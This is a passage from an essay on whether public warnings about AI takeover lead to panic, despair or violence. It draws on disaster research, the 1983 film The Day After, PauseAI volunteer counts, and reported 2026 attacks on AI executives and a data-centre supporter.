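Disaster research gives little support to the fear of public panic that sometimes leads officials to hold back alarming news. The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters from the 1950s onwards, found that panicked flight was rare. People more often helped one another, and the usual difficulty was getting them to take a warning seriously. Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of this research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and came to the same conclusion. When aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99% of the people below the points of impact got out, mostly by walking down the stairs in good order.

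These findings concern fires, floods and attacks, which people can see and usually escape. Quarantelli thought panic was most likely when people felt powerless and believed they might be trapped. Saying that AI will certainly kill everyone comes closer to creating those conditions than saying that it might and that a treaty could prevent it. But a takeover warning is about the coming years, not the next few minutes, so lasting gloom is a more likely bad reaction than panic.

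The nearest historical comparison is *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear war destroying towns in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped it would win people over, and supporters of President Reagan's arms policy feared it would. There was no mass panic, and when William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast, they found hardly any change in views on nuclear policy.

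The film followed weeks of publicity and years of argument about nuclear weapons, so many viewers had already made up their minds. People who hadn't thought much about AI takeover might change their opinions more, as the newcomers at the Harvard event seemed to. But the episode is a reason to doubt that a single frightening broadcast would cause either a mass movement or a breakdown. Reagan, who mattered more than most viewers, saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Some people credit the film, although he had many other reasons to sign.

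Despair is harder to rule out, because people who despair do little that anyone can count. García Martínez met parliamentarians who doubted that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could manage superintelligence. Another parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions practical steps much earlier in her briefings.

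Some frightened people do act. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined a London protest group after a summer of alarming news about AI. She said it was easy to spiral into thinking it was too late, and she wanted to show people that they weren't powerless. PauseAI, a confederation of groups that want to stop people developing advanced AI, was getting about 100 new volunteers a week after the attack on Hugging Face, twice as many as before. In the week of Coxon's warning, it got 681.

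That is a large jump for a small organisation, but it is PauseAI's own count, and it covers only people who responded by volunteering. The count would be the same even if ten times as many people had lost hope and stopped following the news. Nobody can say how common despair is, because there is no good data on distress. Research on fear appeals does suggest that a warning should come with a remedy, if the speaker thinks there is one.

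### Threats and violence

An alleged attack in April 2026 gave people a concrete reason to fear that warnings could lead to violence. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, intending to kill him. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty.

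The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The alleged attacker had published an online essay on the same theme. He therefore held the belief that takeover warnings promote, and gave it as his reason. This is direct evidence of a link in one case, but it doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without the warnings. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) also reported that details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing.

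He had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that a moderator had warned him about one of them, and that PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group. PauseAI argues that people with serious fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act with others. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in saying so because it offers such a way, and being on its server didn't prevent him from carrying out the attack.

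Other incidents have less to do with takeover. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Two days after the firebombing, someone appeared to fire a gun from a car outside Altman's home. *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* (Thubron) reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge, but gives no motive. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man who allegedly threatened employees' children was angry about a supposed theft.

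In October, McCabe (2026) examined the record in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) summarises the findings. McCabe counts the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing as terrorism, and sees a potential for more if some opponents come to see violence as legitimate. McCabe found no deaths, no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign.

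Nearly half of American adults, more than 100 million people, tell YouGov they are concerned about AI ending humanity. The public record contains one serious attack that an alleged attacker connected to that fear, so the risk that any one listener will turn violent is tiny. But with an audience that large, someone could still be killed, and a killing could also discredit everyone who gives the same warning peacefully.

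Silence from campaigners wouldn't remove the danger. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports experts' argument that people can also become desperate when companies describe disruption as inevitable. Altman himself responded to the attack by writing that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Campaigners can still choose what else they tell frightened people. Moreno-Gama's essay blamed extinction on "a few insecure men at the top" and treated the decision as already made. A warning can be just as frank about the probability of takeover while directing people's anger at the lack of laws rather than at individuals.
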